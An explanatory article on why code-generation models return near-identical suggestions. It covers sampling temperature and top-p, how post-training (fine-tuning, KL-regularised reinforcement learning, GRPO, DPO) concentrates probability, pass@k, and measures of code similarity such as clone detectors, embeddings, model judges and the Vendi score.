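# Why code-generation models return near-identical suggestions, and the trade-off between variety and quality

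## How a code model produces several suggestions, and how their likeness is measured

A code-generation model is a language model trained on large collections of text and source code to write programs from a plain-language description or from the code around a programmer's cursor. Many tools return more than one completion for a single request. These completions form a suggestion set, from which a person, or a program that runs tests, picks one. A set of ten helps only if its members differ in ways that matter to the choice, but often they are the same program with different variable names, layout or comment wording. Research on this problem began late enough that Chon, Lee and colleagues (2024) could present *Is Functional Correctness Enough to Evaluate Code Language Models?* as the first thorough study of how varied model-written code is.

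Lee, Chon and colleagues (2025), in *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?*, give an example from a beginner's exercise: how many three-digit passwords exist if each digit may run from 1 to n? Some of the model solutions they collected cube the number with the power operator, some multiply it by itself three times, and some list every password and count the list. A suggestion set of that kind might look like this:

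```python
# Suggestion 1
def count_passwords(n):
    return n ** 3

# Suggestion 2
def count_passwords(n):
    return n * n * n

# Suggestion 3
def count_passwords(n):
    total = n ** 3
    return total

# Suggestion 4
from itertools import product

def count_passwords(n):
    digits = range(1, n + 1)
    return len(list(product(digits, repeat=3)))
```

All four suggestions return 729 when n is 9. Suggestions 1 to 3 are near-identical because they use the same algorithm and differ only in small details. Suggestion 4 uses a different algorithm, which is slower because it builds every password before counting. However, a developer could adapt it to a new rule, such as no repeated digits, by adding a filter, while adapting the cube formula would require working out a new formula.

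Real products offer sets of this size. According to Microsoft's *Examine GitHub Copilot's code completion features*, a keyboard shortcut in GitHub Copilot, an assistant that works inside code editors, opens a tab with up to ten further suggestions. VS Code's documentation also describes "next" and "previous" controls for stepping through alternatives to the grey text at the cursor. For *copilot internals*, the programmer thakkarparth007 took apart an early version of Copilot's editor extension and found that it requested one to three completions for the text at the cursor, to keep the delay short, and ten by default for the separate panel. Developers who call a model from their own software can often set the number of completions with a parameter, usually named `n`. *Sampling*, a documentation page from the French model developer Mistral, states that the customer pays for the input only once,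 however many completions are returned. It also states that each completion will be unique, but the sampling procedure does not guarantee this.

### From token probabilities to ten programs

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a fragment of a word, a symbol or a run of spaces. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the formula with a temperature $t$, which the user can set:

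$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$. At $t = 1$ the formula gives the model's learned probabilities. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. If one token is 24 times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is $24^{1/t}$ times as likely at temperature $t$.

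Suppose that in the password exercise a single token determines the algorithm, and that at temperature 1 the model gives 96% probability to the token that begins the cube formula and 4% to the token that begins the enumeration. At temperature 0.2, the probability of the enumeration is about one in eight million. It rises to 1.8% at 0.8 and 6.6% at 1.2.

To fill a suggestion set, the software normally repeats the whole process from the same prompt. In this method, called independent sampling, each completion comes from the same distribution and has no influence on the others, so later completions can repeat earlier ones. In the example, the chance that a set of ten contains at least one enumeration is 17% at temperature 0.8, about a third at temperature 1 and about half at 1.2.

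Another setting, top-p or nucleus sampling, can remove the alternative altogether. Holtzman and colleagues proposed it because a model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are likely enough to be chosen that they can spoil a text. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, discards the rest and rescales what remains. Chon and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both set $p$ to 0.95. At that value and temperature 1, the cube token in the example reaches the threshold by itself, so the enumeration never appears, even in a set of a thousand suggestions.

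The same settings can leave the wording free to vary. Holtzman and colleagues show that next-token distributions differ greatly from one position to another. At some positions the distribution is flat, with tens or hundreds of reasonable tokens, while at others nearly all the probability is on one or a few. The name of a new variable is likely to have a flat distribution, since `total`, `result` and `count` would all work. If the choice of algorithm depends on a position where one token has nearly all the probability, the suggestions will use different names but the same algorithm, and the set will look more varied than it is.

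The simplest cause of identical suggestions is a temperature of zero. A user on OpenAI's developer forum asked why Codex, the company's early code model, had returned the same text five times when asked for five completions (*Why codex is returning same response for all top_n results?*). The request had set the temperature to 0. Because dividing by a temperature of zero is undefined, software instead takes the most probable token at every step, which makes every completion the same. Mistral advises users in its documentation to set a temperature above 0 if they want different outputs.

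A higher temperature eliminates exact duplicates, but much of the similarity remains. Chon and colleagues generated ten completions per problem at temperatures 0.2 and 0.8 for HumanEval, a collection of short Python exercises with tests. They then ran a clone detector, a tool that flags copied code by comparing tokens. For the 13-billion-parameter version of the open code model CodeLlama trained to follow instructions, the detector flagged 97.7% of the comparisons as copies at 0.2 and 65.4% at 0.8. Users cannot keep raising the temperature to get more variety, because dividing by $t$ makes a different algorithm more likely but also makes a misplaced bracket or a wrong index more likely.

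### The training stages and mode collapse

Sampling can only reshape the probabilities that a model supplies, so the next thing to examine is the training that produced them. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the stages of this training for Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released the weights, the data and a copy of the model after each stage.

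The first stage of training produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token of text and code. For Olmo 3, this stage covered about six trillion tokens. All later training is called post-training. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. One Olmo 3 line learned from about 2.3 million worked answers written by two other models. Preference tuning then uses judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers either train the model on these judgements directly, using direct preference optimization (DPO), or train a separate reward model to predict the judgements and use its predictions to train the model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes answers, an automatic check such as a set of unit tests determines which are correct, and training makes the answers that pass more likely.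 Developers may skip stages. For example, six of the Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues examined went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's probability on a few outputs when other acceptable ones exist. The "mode" is the peak of the distribution. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes mode collapse as a side effect of post-training, after which models favour a narrow set of responses over the wider space of plausible ones. This happens partly because common training objectives reward a model for putting probability on the best-scoring answer but not for keeping alternatives. Concentration is not a defect when a task has one sensible solution, such as cubing a number, because a good model should return that solution every time. The term applies only when the model passes over alternatives that someone could have used.

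### Pass@k, and what variety adds to it

For a program that chooses among suggestions by running tests, variety has a value that researchers can calculate. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes the tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex and HumanEval, estimate it by drawing a larger number $n$ of samples for each problem (they used 200), counting the $c$ samples that pass, and computing

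$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

averaged over the problems. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain no correct program.

Two models can both have a pass@1 of 30% but differ widely in pass@10. If every sample from the first model has an independent 30% chance of being correct on every problem, its pass@10 is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or 97%. If the second model always solves three problems in ten and never solves the rest, its pass@10 is still 30%, because the ten samples for each problem either all pass or all fail.

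Real models fall between these extremes. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which a single sample from the largest Codex model passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten independent samples, the chance that at least one passes is 84% for the second problem but only about 5% for the third. With a hundred samples, it is 39% for the third. Across the whole benchmark, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. The best temperature also rose with the number of samples. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of the larger set.

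These gains depend on having a way to tell which program is right. Chen and colleagues tested this with Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on self-contained functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample per problem, and 77.5% with a hundred samples and the unit tests to select among them. When they instead selected the sample with the highest average token probability, which requires no tests, it solved 44.5%.

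Pass@k also does not measure variety among correct programs. Ten copies of one correct program earn the same score as ten correct programs that each use a different algorithm. Pass@k can therefore rise steadily on a benchmark while the correct answers become more alike, and detecting this requires comparing the programs themselves.

### Four levels of likeness

Two programs can be alike in their text, syntax tree (the nested structure of statements and expressions that a compiler extracts), algorithm, or behaviour on tests. Different tools measure each kind of likeness.

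| Level | Two programs are alike when they share | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|
| Text | words and symbols in the same order | n-gram overlap, edit distance, token-based clone detectors |
| Syntax tree | the same structure of statements and expressions | subtree distance, plagiarism detectors |
| Algorithm | the same method of solving the problem | code embeddings, dependency graphs, model judges |
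| Behaviour | the same outputs on the same inputs | execution |

Text measures take little compute but can easily give misleading results. Both functions below add up a list of numbers, and the second is the first with its variables renamed.

```python
def f(xs):
    total = 0
    for x in xs:
        total += x
    return total

def f(values):
    result = 0
    for item in values:
        result += item
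    return result
```

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens, and a simple overlap score is the number of distinct n-grams that two programs share, divided by the number that occur in either. For runs of two tokens, the functions above share 5 out of 29, an overlap of 17%. Changing only `+=` to `-=` in the first function makes its result wrong for almost every list, yet the changed version shares 15 out of 19 two-token runs with the original, or 79%. The score therefore rates the broken version as much more similar to the first function than the second function is, even though the second function behaves identically to the first.

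Chen and colleagues found the same problem with BLEU, an n-gram score from machine translation. When they scored Codex samples against reference solutions, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

A comparison of syntax trees ignores layout and comments, and if it also replaces every name with a placeholder, the two summing functions become identical. Karouzos and colleagues break each tree into its subtrees and compute, for each pair of correct programs, the share of subtrees that the two do not have in common. Plagiarism detectors for student assignments achieve a similar result by converting each program into a sequence of token types, without names, and searching for long stretches that two sequences share. Both methods still overcount differences. For example, `n ** 3` and `n * n * n` have different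 trees, though developers would consider them the same algorithm.

Algorithmic similarity has no mechanical definition, so every measure of it is an approximation. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* argues that existing code-similarity scores do not necessarily reflect it. One approximation is an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a program so that related programs receive nearby lists. Embeddings can be insensitive to differences that a clone detector picks up. On the CodeLlama completions for which the clone detector's figure fell from 97.7% to 65.4%, Chon and colleagues found that embedding similarity fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%.

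Another approximation is a model judge, a language model that receives two programs and instructions for comparing them. Chon and colleagues gave GPT-4 a five-step scale. A 5 means an exact copy, 4 means changes to names, literals or comments, 3 means simple changes such as another type of loop, 2 means large rearrangements around the same core algorithm, and 1 means entirely different logic. They also asked 15 graduate students in computer science to rate 100 pairs of programs without any guidelines. GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.77 with the students' ratings, compared with 0.55 for the clone detector and 0.52 for the embedding.

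That is good evidence that model judges are the best of the three, but weaker evidence that they work well. Lee and colleagues used a smaller judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to sort solutions to the password exercise. It correctly matched `N^3` with `N * N * N`, and correctly separated the formula from a program that looped over all the combinations. But it also rated the `itertools.product` version as similar to the formula, giving the reason that both count the possible combinations. The judge had compared the programs' purpose, which any two correct solutions share, instead of their method.

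People also disagree about which solutions count as different. Some regard breadth-first and depth-first search as the same way of walking through a graph, for instance, while others regard them as two ways. In a study by Lee and colleagues, participants accepted 91% of the judge's verdicts on pairs with small differences in text and 72% on pairs with large ones. Participants agreed poorly with one another on the most different pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

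More recent models have not removed the ambiguity. In *DivAlgo*, a benchmark of algorithmically different human solutions, Jangra and Muresan (2026) had six commercial models judge 100 pairs of programs. The models largely agreed on which pairs were more alike than others, but disagreed about how alike two programs must be to count as the same algorithm. They also tested an embedding and a measure based on program dependency graphs, which record which statements supply data to others or control whether they run, against the judges' combined verdict. They report the area under the curve, the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen "different" pair as more different than a randomly chosen "same" pair. The embedding scored 0.71 and the dependency-graph measure 0.66, where guessing would score 0.5. These scores are tolerable for averages over thousands of programs, but too low to settle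 whether two particular suggestions are different.

Behaviour is the easiest level to observe, since one only has to run the programs. Execution is indispensable for separating correct programs from incorrect ones, but it cannot by itself distinguish one correct algorithm from another, because all correct programs behave alike. How reliably it identifies correct programs also depends on the tests, and HumanEval has an average of 7.7 per problem. A finer method records the intermediate states of a running program and aligns them with those of another. Jangra and Muresan call this method precise, but note that it does not extend to problems without a tractable intermediate structure.

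At any level of comparison, errors can increase measured diversity, since programs that fail in different ways count as varied even though none of them is useful. Researchers therefore often measure correct-only diversity, the variety among the outputs that pass the tests. Karouzos and colleagues compute embedding distance over all the samples and again over the correct ones, and attribute the difference to mistakes. A related measure, effective semantic diversity, also counts only outputs that meet a standard of quality. Chon and colleagues found that correct programs on HumanEval were generally more similar to each other than the full set was. On the harder problems in APPS, a larger benchmark, correct programs tended to be less similar than the full set, because the filter removed many similar programs that were wrong.

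### Counting with the Vendi score

Comparing programs in pairs doesn't show how many different programs a set contains. One way to find out is to group the programs by algorithm and count the groups. Lee and colleagues do this, and they also estimate how many groups would appear in a smaller random sample from the set. If eight programs in a set of ten use one algorithm and two use another, a developer who reads five of them at random will see 1.78 algorithms on average.

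Sorting requires a yes-or-no verdict on every pair. The Vendi score does without one. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took the idea from ecology, where an effective number of species discounts the rare ones. The user supplies a similarity function that gives 1 for a program compared with itself and 0 for two programs with nothing in common. The results for all pairs of $n$ programs fill a table $K$ with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. If $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

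$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right),$$

where terms with $\lambda_i = 0$ count as zero. The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to one, so, as *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains, they can stand in for a probability distribution, and the sum with its minus sign is that distribution's entropy. The score runs from 1, when all the programs are the same, to $n$, when no two have anything in common.

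If a set contains eight copies of one program and two of an unrelated one, its table has a block of ones for each program and zeros elsewhere. Each block contributes one nonzero eigenvalue equal to its share of the set, here 0.8 and 0.2, and the other eight eigenvalues are zero. The entropy is $-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.50$, and its exponential, the Vendi score, is about 1.65. The score is lower than the number of distinct programs, 2, because the second program is less common than the first. Five copies of each would score exactly 2.

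The Vendi score depends on the similarity function. Suppose ten programs differ slightly from each other, and an embedding gives every pair a similarity of 0.9. The eigenvalues are then 0.91 once and 0.01 nine times, and the score is again 1.65, although these programs may be a single algorithm with ten choices of variable names, while the earlier set held two algorithms. Vendi scores are comparable only between sets of similar size under the same similarity function, and Friedman and Dieng add that a measure of quality should be reported with the score.

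## What the mathematics of sampling and training predicts

The number of different programs in a suggestion set depends on how many completions the software draws and on how the model divides its probability among the ways of solving the problem. Call each way a strategy. If strategy $i$ has probability $p_i$, then $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, so the expected number of distinct strategies in the set is

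$$E[D_n] = \sum_i \left(1 - (1-p_i)^n\right).$$

If a model chooses among three strategies with probabilities 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, ten draws will almost certainly include the first. They have a 52% chance of including the second and a 26% chance of including the third, so they contain 1.8 distinct strategies on average. About a third of such sets contain only the first strategy. A hundred draws would contain 2.95 distinct strategies on average, but few developers will read a hundred programs.

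A temperature of 2 would replace each probability with its square root and rescale the results, giving 0.68, 0.19 and 0.12. Ten draws would then contain 2.6 different strategies on average. However, this calculation applies the temperature to whole strategies, which sampling software cannot do. The software applies it to every token, including the many for which only one choice is right.

Suppose that one token determines the strategy and that the rest of the program has 100 tokens. At each of these positions, a single wrong token has a probability of 0.1% at temperature 1, and choosing it breaks the program. The results for a set of ten are:

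| Temperature | Programs without an error | Distinct strategies | Distinct strategies with at least one working program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1.2 | 73% | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4% | 2.6 | 0.4 |

Raising the temperature adds only a little variety before errors make the set of suggestions useless. Longer programs tolerate a smaller increase because they have more positions where an error can occur. Getting much more variety without these errors requires a model whose training produced less lopsided probabilities.

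### Likelihood training copies its data

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both adjust the model to give the training examples as high a probability as possible. This is equivalent to minimising a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Likelihood training minimizes it, with $p$ as the distribution of the data and $q$ as the model's. A perfectly trained model therefore reproduces the proportions in its data. If nine in ten solutions to a kind of problem use a loop, the model will use a loop nine times in ten.

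The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. When the data distribution comes first, the penalty is large if the model gives almost no probability to an example that occurs in the data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this direction, the forward KL, as "mode covering", because it pushes the model to spread its probability over everything common in the data. The objective does not favour output narrower than the data, so if supervised fine-tuning narrows a model's output, the first thing to check is the mix of training examples.

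The training examples often come from another model, called a teacher. Suppose that human programmers use three strategies in the proportions 60, 25 and 15%. Ten samples from a model that reproduces those proportions contain 2.7 different strategies on average. If the examples come instead from a teacher with the proportions 90, 7 and 3%, the average falls to 1.8, and more examples from the same teacher won't raise it. Adding a second teacher helps only if it favors different strategies. One that used the second strategy 90% of the time would raise the average to about 2.3.

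Karouzos and colleagues offer this explanation for the narrow output of the Olmo 3 line that learned from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Small samples can make the problem worse. If the teacher in the example gives ten answers, there is a 74% chance that none of them uses its 3% strategy, although a model that learns from many similar problems may still learn the strategy from the others.

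### The optimum of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not train a model to match a data distribution. If the reward $R(y)$ is 1 for a program that passes the tests and 0 for one that fails, the expected reward is the probability of writing a correct program. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that this objective has infinitely many optima. A model that always writes the same correct program scores 1, and so does a model that spreads all its probability over a thousand correct programs.

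Many developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. With $\pi$ for the model's distribution, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y) R(y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

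$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator becomes a probability distribution once it is divided by its sum $Z$. If $G(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta} / Z$, then

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, G).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero. The unique optimum is therefore $\pi = G$, which multiplies each program's reference probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales the results.

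Suppose the reference model writes correct program A with probability 0.50, correct program B with probability 0.05, and incorrect programs the rest of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier for a correct program is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

| Output | Reference probability | After multiplication | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.50 | 11,013 | 90.9% |
| Program B | 0.05 | 1,101 | 9.1% |
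| Errors | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.004% |

The errors almost disappear, and the ratio of A to B stays at 10:1. On average, ten draws contain 1.4 distinct correct programs under the reference model and 1.6 under the optimum, because some of the probability that errors used to take up goes to B. A weaker penalty would not change the ratio either. Dymetman shows that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with its incorrect outputs filtered out.

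The filter can still change the mix of algorithms. Suppose a model attempts an iterative solution 60% of the time and a recursive one 40% of the time, but 80% of its iterative programs pass and only 20% of its recursive ones do. The ratio of iterative to recursive programs is then 3:2 among all its attempts and 6:1 among the correct ones, and the optimum keeps the 6:1 ratio. Recursion becomes much rarer among all the suggestions, although the variety among the correct programs does not change.

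Unequal rewards have a much stronger effect. Rewards can differ when they come from a reward model, or when they include a bonus for short programs or partial credit for passing some of the tests. If A's reward is 0.2 higher than B's, the ratio between them is multiplied by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or 7.4, so 10:1 becomes about 74:1. Ten draws then contain an average of about 1.1 distinct programs. If B's reward is 0.2 higher instead, the ratio falls to 1.35:1, and a difference of 0.23 would make the two equally likely.

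### Does the objective itself cause mode collapse?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) argues from this formula that solving the training problem correctly leads to a loss of diversity, for two reasons. First, when the penalty is weak, small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. At $\beta = 0.001$, which the paper describes as a commonly used value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one of two initially equal answers more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. Second, when rewards are equal, training never raises the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common one, however weak the penalty.

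The mathematics is sound, but whether it shows collapse depends on the definition. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that it prevents mode collapse, because every output the reference model can produce keeps some probability. Neither definition is much help to a developer who sees ten suggestions. Under the first, program B, at 9%, might count as lost to collapse even though it appears in 61% of sets. Under the second, a program with a probability of one in a billion counts as preserved.

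When rewards are equal, the optimum preserves the reference model's existing imbalance, so the title's "designed to mode collapse" is too strong. The imbalance is severe only if it was already severe in the reference model, a condition that GX-Chen and colleagues state. When rewards are unequal and the penalty is weak, the title is fair.

They also find that reversing the order of the distributions in the penalty does not solve the problem. The penalty is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, and the optimum is $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) / (\Lambda - R(y))$. The constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Equal rewards again leave A and B at 10:1. At $\beta = 0.01$, a reward gap of 0.2 moves the ratio to about 400:1, compared with nearly five billion to one under the usual penalty. A set of ten would almost never contain B in either case.

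The argument applies to code models only if their training includes a KL penalty. Karouzos and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning stage of the main Olmo 3 models had none, and Dymetman notes that other developers have dropped it too. Without the penalty, the formula no longer identifies a single optimum, and all distributions over correct programs are again equally good.

The theory also assumes that training reaches the optimum, but GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiment suggests that it often doesn't. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either answer. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended with the model giving a single answer. In most runs that answer was 1, which the model was more likely to give from the start. The formula predicts that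 the ratio of 1s to 2s would stay the same, so it can't explain the runs that settled on 2. It explains the others only if the model hardly ever answered 2 before training. Their remaining experiments used creative questions and drug molecules, so they didn't test the theory on code.

### Why training can overshoot the optimum

One explanation lies in how the updates work. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a model with a separate adjustable score for each possible outcome, trained by small steps in the direction that raises expected reward. Let $a_i$ be the advantage of outcome $i$, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. They prove that

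$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

Two correct programs with equal rewards have the same advantage $a$, so the right-hand side is $a(p_i - p_j)$. This is positive whenever program $i$ is more common than program $j$ and the model still makes some errors. The more common program gets more credit only because the model writes it more often, so its lead grows.

With no KL penalty, solving the equation for programs A and B gives a ratio that starts at 10:1 and rises as errors become rarer. It reaches 25:1 when errors have fallen to 10% of outputs, about 82:1 at 1%, and about 260:1 at 0.1%. At the 1% point, ten draws contain on average 1.1 distinct correct programs, compared with 1.6 at the KL-regularised optimum.

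The equation describes average updates, so this result does not require bad luck in sampling. It depends on the factor $p_i$ in the updates. If each step changed the log-probability of an outcome in proportion to its advantage alone, the ratio between equally rewarded programs would never change. Sinha and colleagues also describe collapse as inevitable regardless of KL regularisation. That claim is too strong, because a penalty changes the objective, and in their simple setting the new optimum is the distribution $G$ derived above, with A and B at 10:1. A weak penalty may restore that ratio so slowly that training ends first.

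Sampling adds a second source of imbalance. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Dymetman calls the dominant algorithm for this kind of training, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Every correct answer in the group gets the same credit, but an answer missing from the group gets none. A strategy with a probability of 5% is missing from about two thirds of groups of eight. If chance lowers that probability, the strategy will be missing more often in the next round, and at 1% it is missing from 92% of groups. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies this cycle as the mechanism of collapse under GRPO and checks each step in small experiments where the whole distribution is visible.

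A third explanation is that the model may be unable to represent the optimum. A model can write one correct program every time by learning a single sequence of tokens, but to spread its probability over all correct programs in the right proportions, it has to coordinate its choices wherever those programs diverge. Dymetman demonstrates the difference with strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, that are correct if the first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 strings are correct. The model being trained chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it cannot take the first symbol into account when choosing the third.

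At $\beta = 0.2$, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the model can produce by repeating the previous symbol. At $\beta = 0.1$, it put 97% on 000 alone. Other settings of the same model came much closer to the ideal distribution, but they produced more incorrect strings, so they scored lower on the objective. Dymetman then removed the restriction so the model could represent the optimum exactly. With weak penalties it still collapsed, because the early updates pushed it towards a single answer. Starting from a model trained with a moderate penalty greatly reduced the problem. The example is tiny, and Dymetman's prediction for real language models is qualitative.

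The derivation above also helps to settle a disagreement about whether the direction of the KL divergence causes lost diversity. It shows that training with the usual penalty minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, G)$, a reverse KL, with the model's own distribution first. This direction penalises a model for writing poor answers but hardly at all for omitting good ones. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) both attribute lost diversity to it. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the direction matters only when the model is too restricted to match its target. They argue that a flexible model can reach the same target with either direction, so its diversity depends on the target's shape. Dymetman's restricted example supports the first view, and GX-Chen and colleagues' formula supports the second. Nobody has established how restricted a large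 code model is in this sense.

The most sweeping theoretical claim comes from Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They define a strategy as a group of answers that training pushes up or down together, and find that on mathematics problems these groups roughly match methods a person would recognise. They prove that, under assumptions about learning rate and answer length, GRPO and two of its variants will, with high probability, concentrate nearly all the probability for a question on one strategy. They also prove that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate across many questions. Together, the two theorems predict that prolonged training eventually destroys accuracy as well as variety. Huang and colleagues observed sudden drops in accuracy in two model families. They further prove that a fixed KL penalty fails when the reward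 gap between the best two strategies is large relative to $\beta$. This agrees with the formula for $G$, which implies that the penalty can hold the ratio steady when the gap is zero.

### Preference tuning and typical answers

Rewards are rarely equal in preference tuning, because the data consist of judgements that one answer is better than another. The usual model of these judgements sets the difference between two answers' rewards equal to the log-odds that raters prefer A to B. If 60% of raters prefer A, the difference is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 58. Two programs that were equally likely before tuning end up at 58:1, and a 10:1 ratio becomes about 580:1. A mild majority preference therefore makes the model produce A far more often than B, although 40% of raters prefer B.

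DPO aims at the same optimum without a reward model. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred answer $y_l$, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts log-odds into a probability. Only the difference between the two terms counts, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely. If the preferred answer drops from 2% to 1% and the dispreferred one from 1% to 0.01%, the loss improves. Two thirds of the probability that the pair used to hold has then gone to outputs that may not appear in the training data at all. Karouzos and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues (2025) for this effect, known as likelihood displacement.

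They also cite Ma and colleagues (2025) for the argument that an imbalance in DPO's gradients suppresses dispreferred answers. Such an imbalance can arise because the loss function's sensitivity to each answer's probability is inversely proportional to that probability. Once the dispreferred answer is the less likely of the two, lowering its probability further reduces the loss more than raising the preferred answer's probability by the same amount. Suppressing the dispreferred program is useful when it is wrong, but when both programs work and the raters merely liked one better, it removes an alternative that someone could have used.

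Raters' tastes may also favour answers that were already common. Zhang and colleagues (2025), who introduced a prompting method called verbalized sampling, hypothesise that people tend to prefer familiar, typical text. *Forty Shades of Blue* cites their work as evidence that biased preference data reduce diversity. A simple way to express the hypothesis is to suppose that the reward is an answer's true quality $Q(y)$ plus a bonus for typicality, $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

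$$G(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{Q(y)/\beta}.$$

The bonus raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than one. If $\alpha = \beta$, it squares the ratio between the probabilities of two equally good programs, so 10:1 becomes 100:1. A temperature of 0.5 would have the same effect if software could apply it to whole programs.

The hypothesis is plausible for code, since programmers often prefer familiar idioms. But familiar code may also be easier to read and maintain, in which case raters who favor it are responding to quality and the bonus is not a bias. Preference data alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. When the reward depends only on passing unit tests, raters' preference for familiar code does not affect it, so the hypothesis predicts no narrowing from this cause.

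### What pass@k rewards

Developers who want at least one correct program in a set could train for that directly. For a single problem, *Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2026) expresses pass@k as the expected maximum of the $k$ test results, each 0 or 1, so a set of copies of one correct program earns the full score. If the model solves the problem with probability $p$ per sample, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, which depends on the total probability of correct programs and not on how the model divides that probability among them. In the earlier example, pass@10 is 99.97% for the reference model, and moving all of B's probability to A would leave it unchanged.

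Training for pass@k gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves. If $p$ is the probability that a single sample solves a problem, pass@k rises with $p$ at a rate of $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. For $k = 10$, this rate is 6.3 on a problem the model solves 5% of the time and 0.02 on one it solves half the time. For pass@1, the rate is 1 on both.

Pass@10, the share of problems solved by at least one of ten attempts, rewards variety when the model cannot tell which approach a problem needs. Suppose a description fits two kinds of problem, which the model cannot distinguish. Approach A works for 60% of the problems and approach B for the other 40%. Always using A gives the best possible pass@1, 60%, but pass@10 is also 60% because all ten attempts fail on the remaining problems. Choosing at random between A and B lowers pass@1 to 50% but raises pass@10 to 99.9%. Only one approach works for each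 problem, so a varied set of attempts at it must include some that fail.

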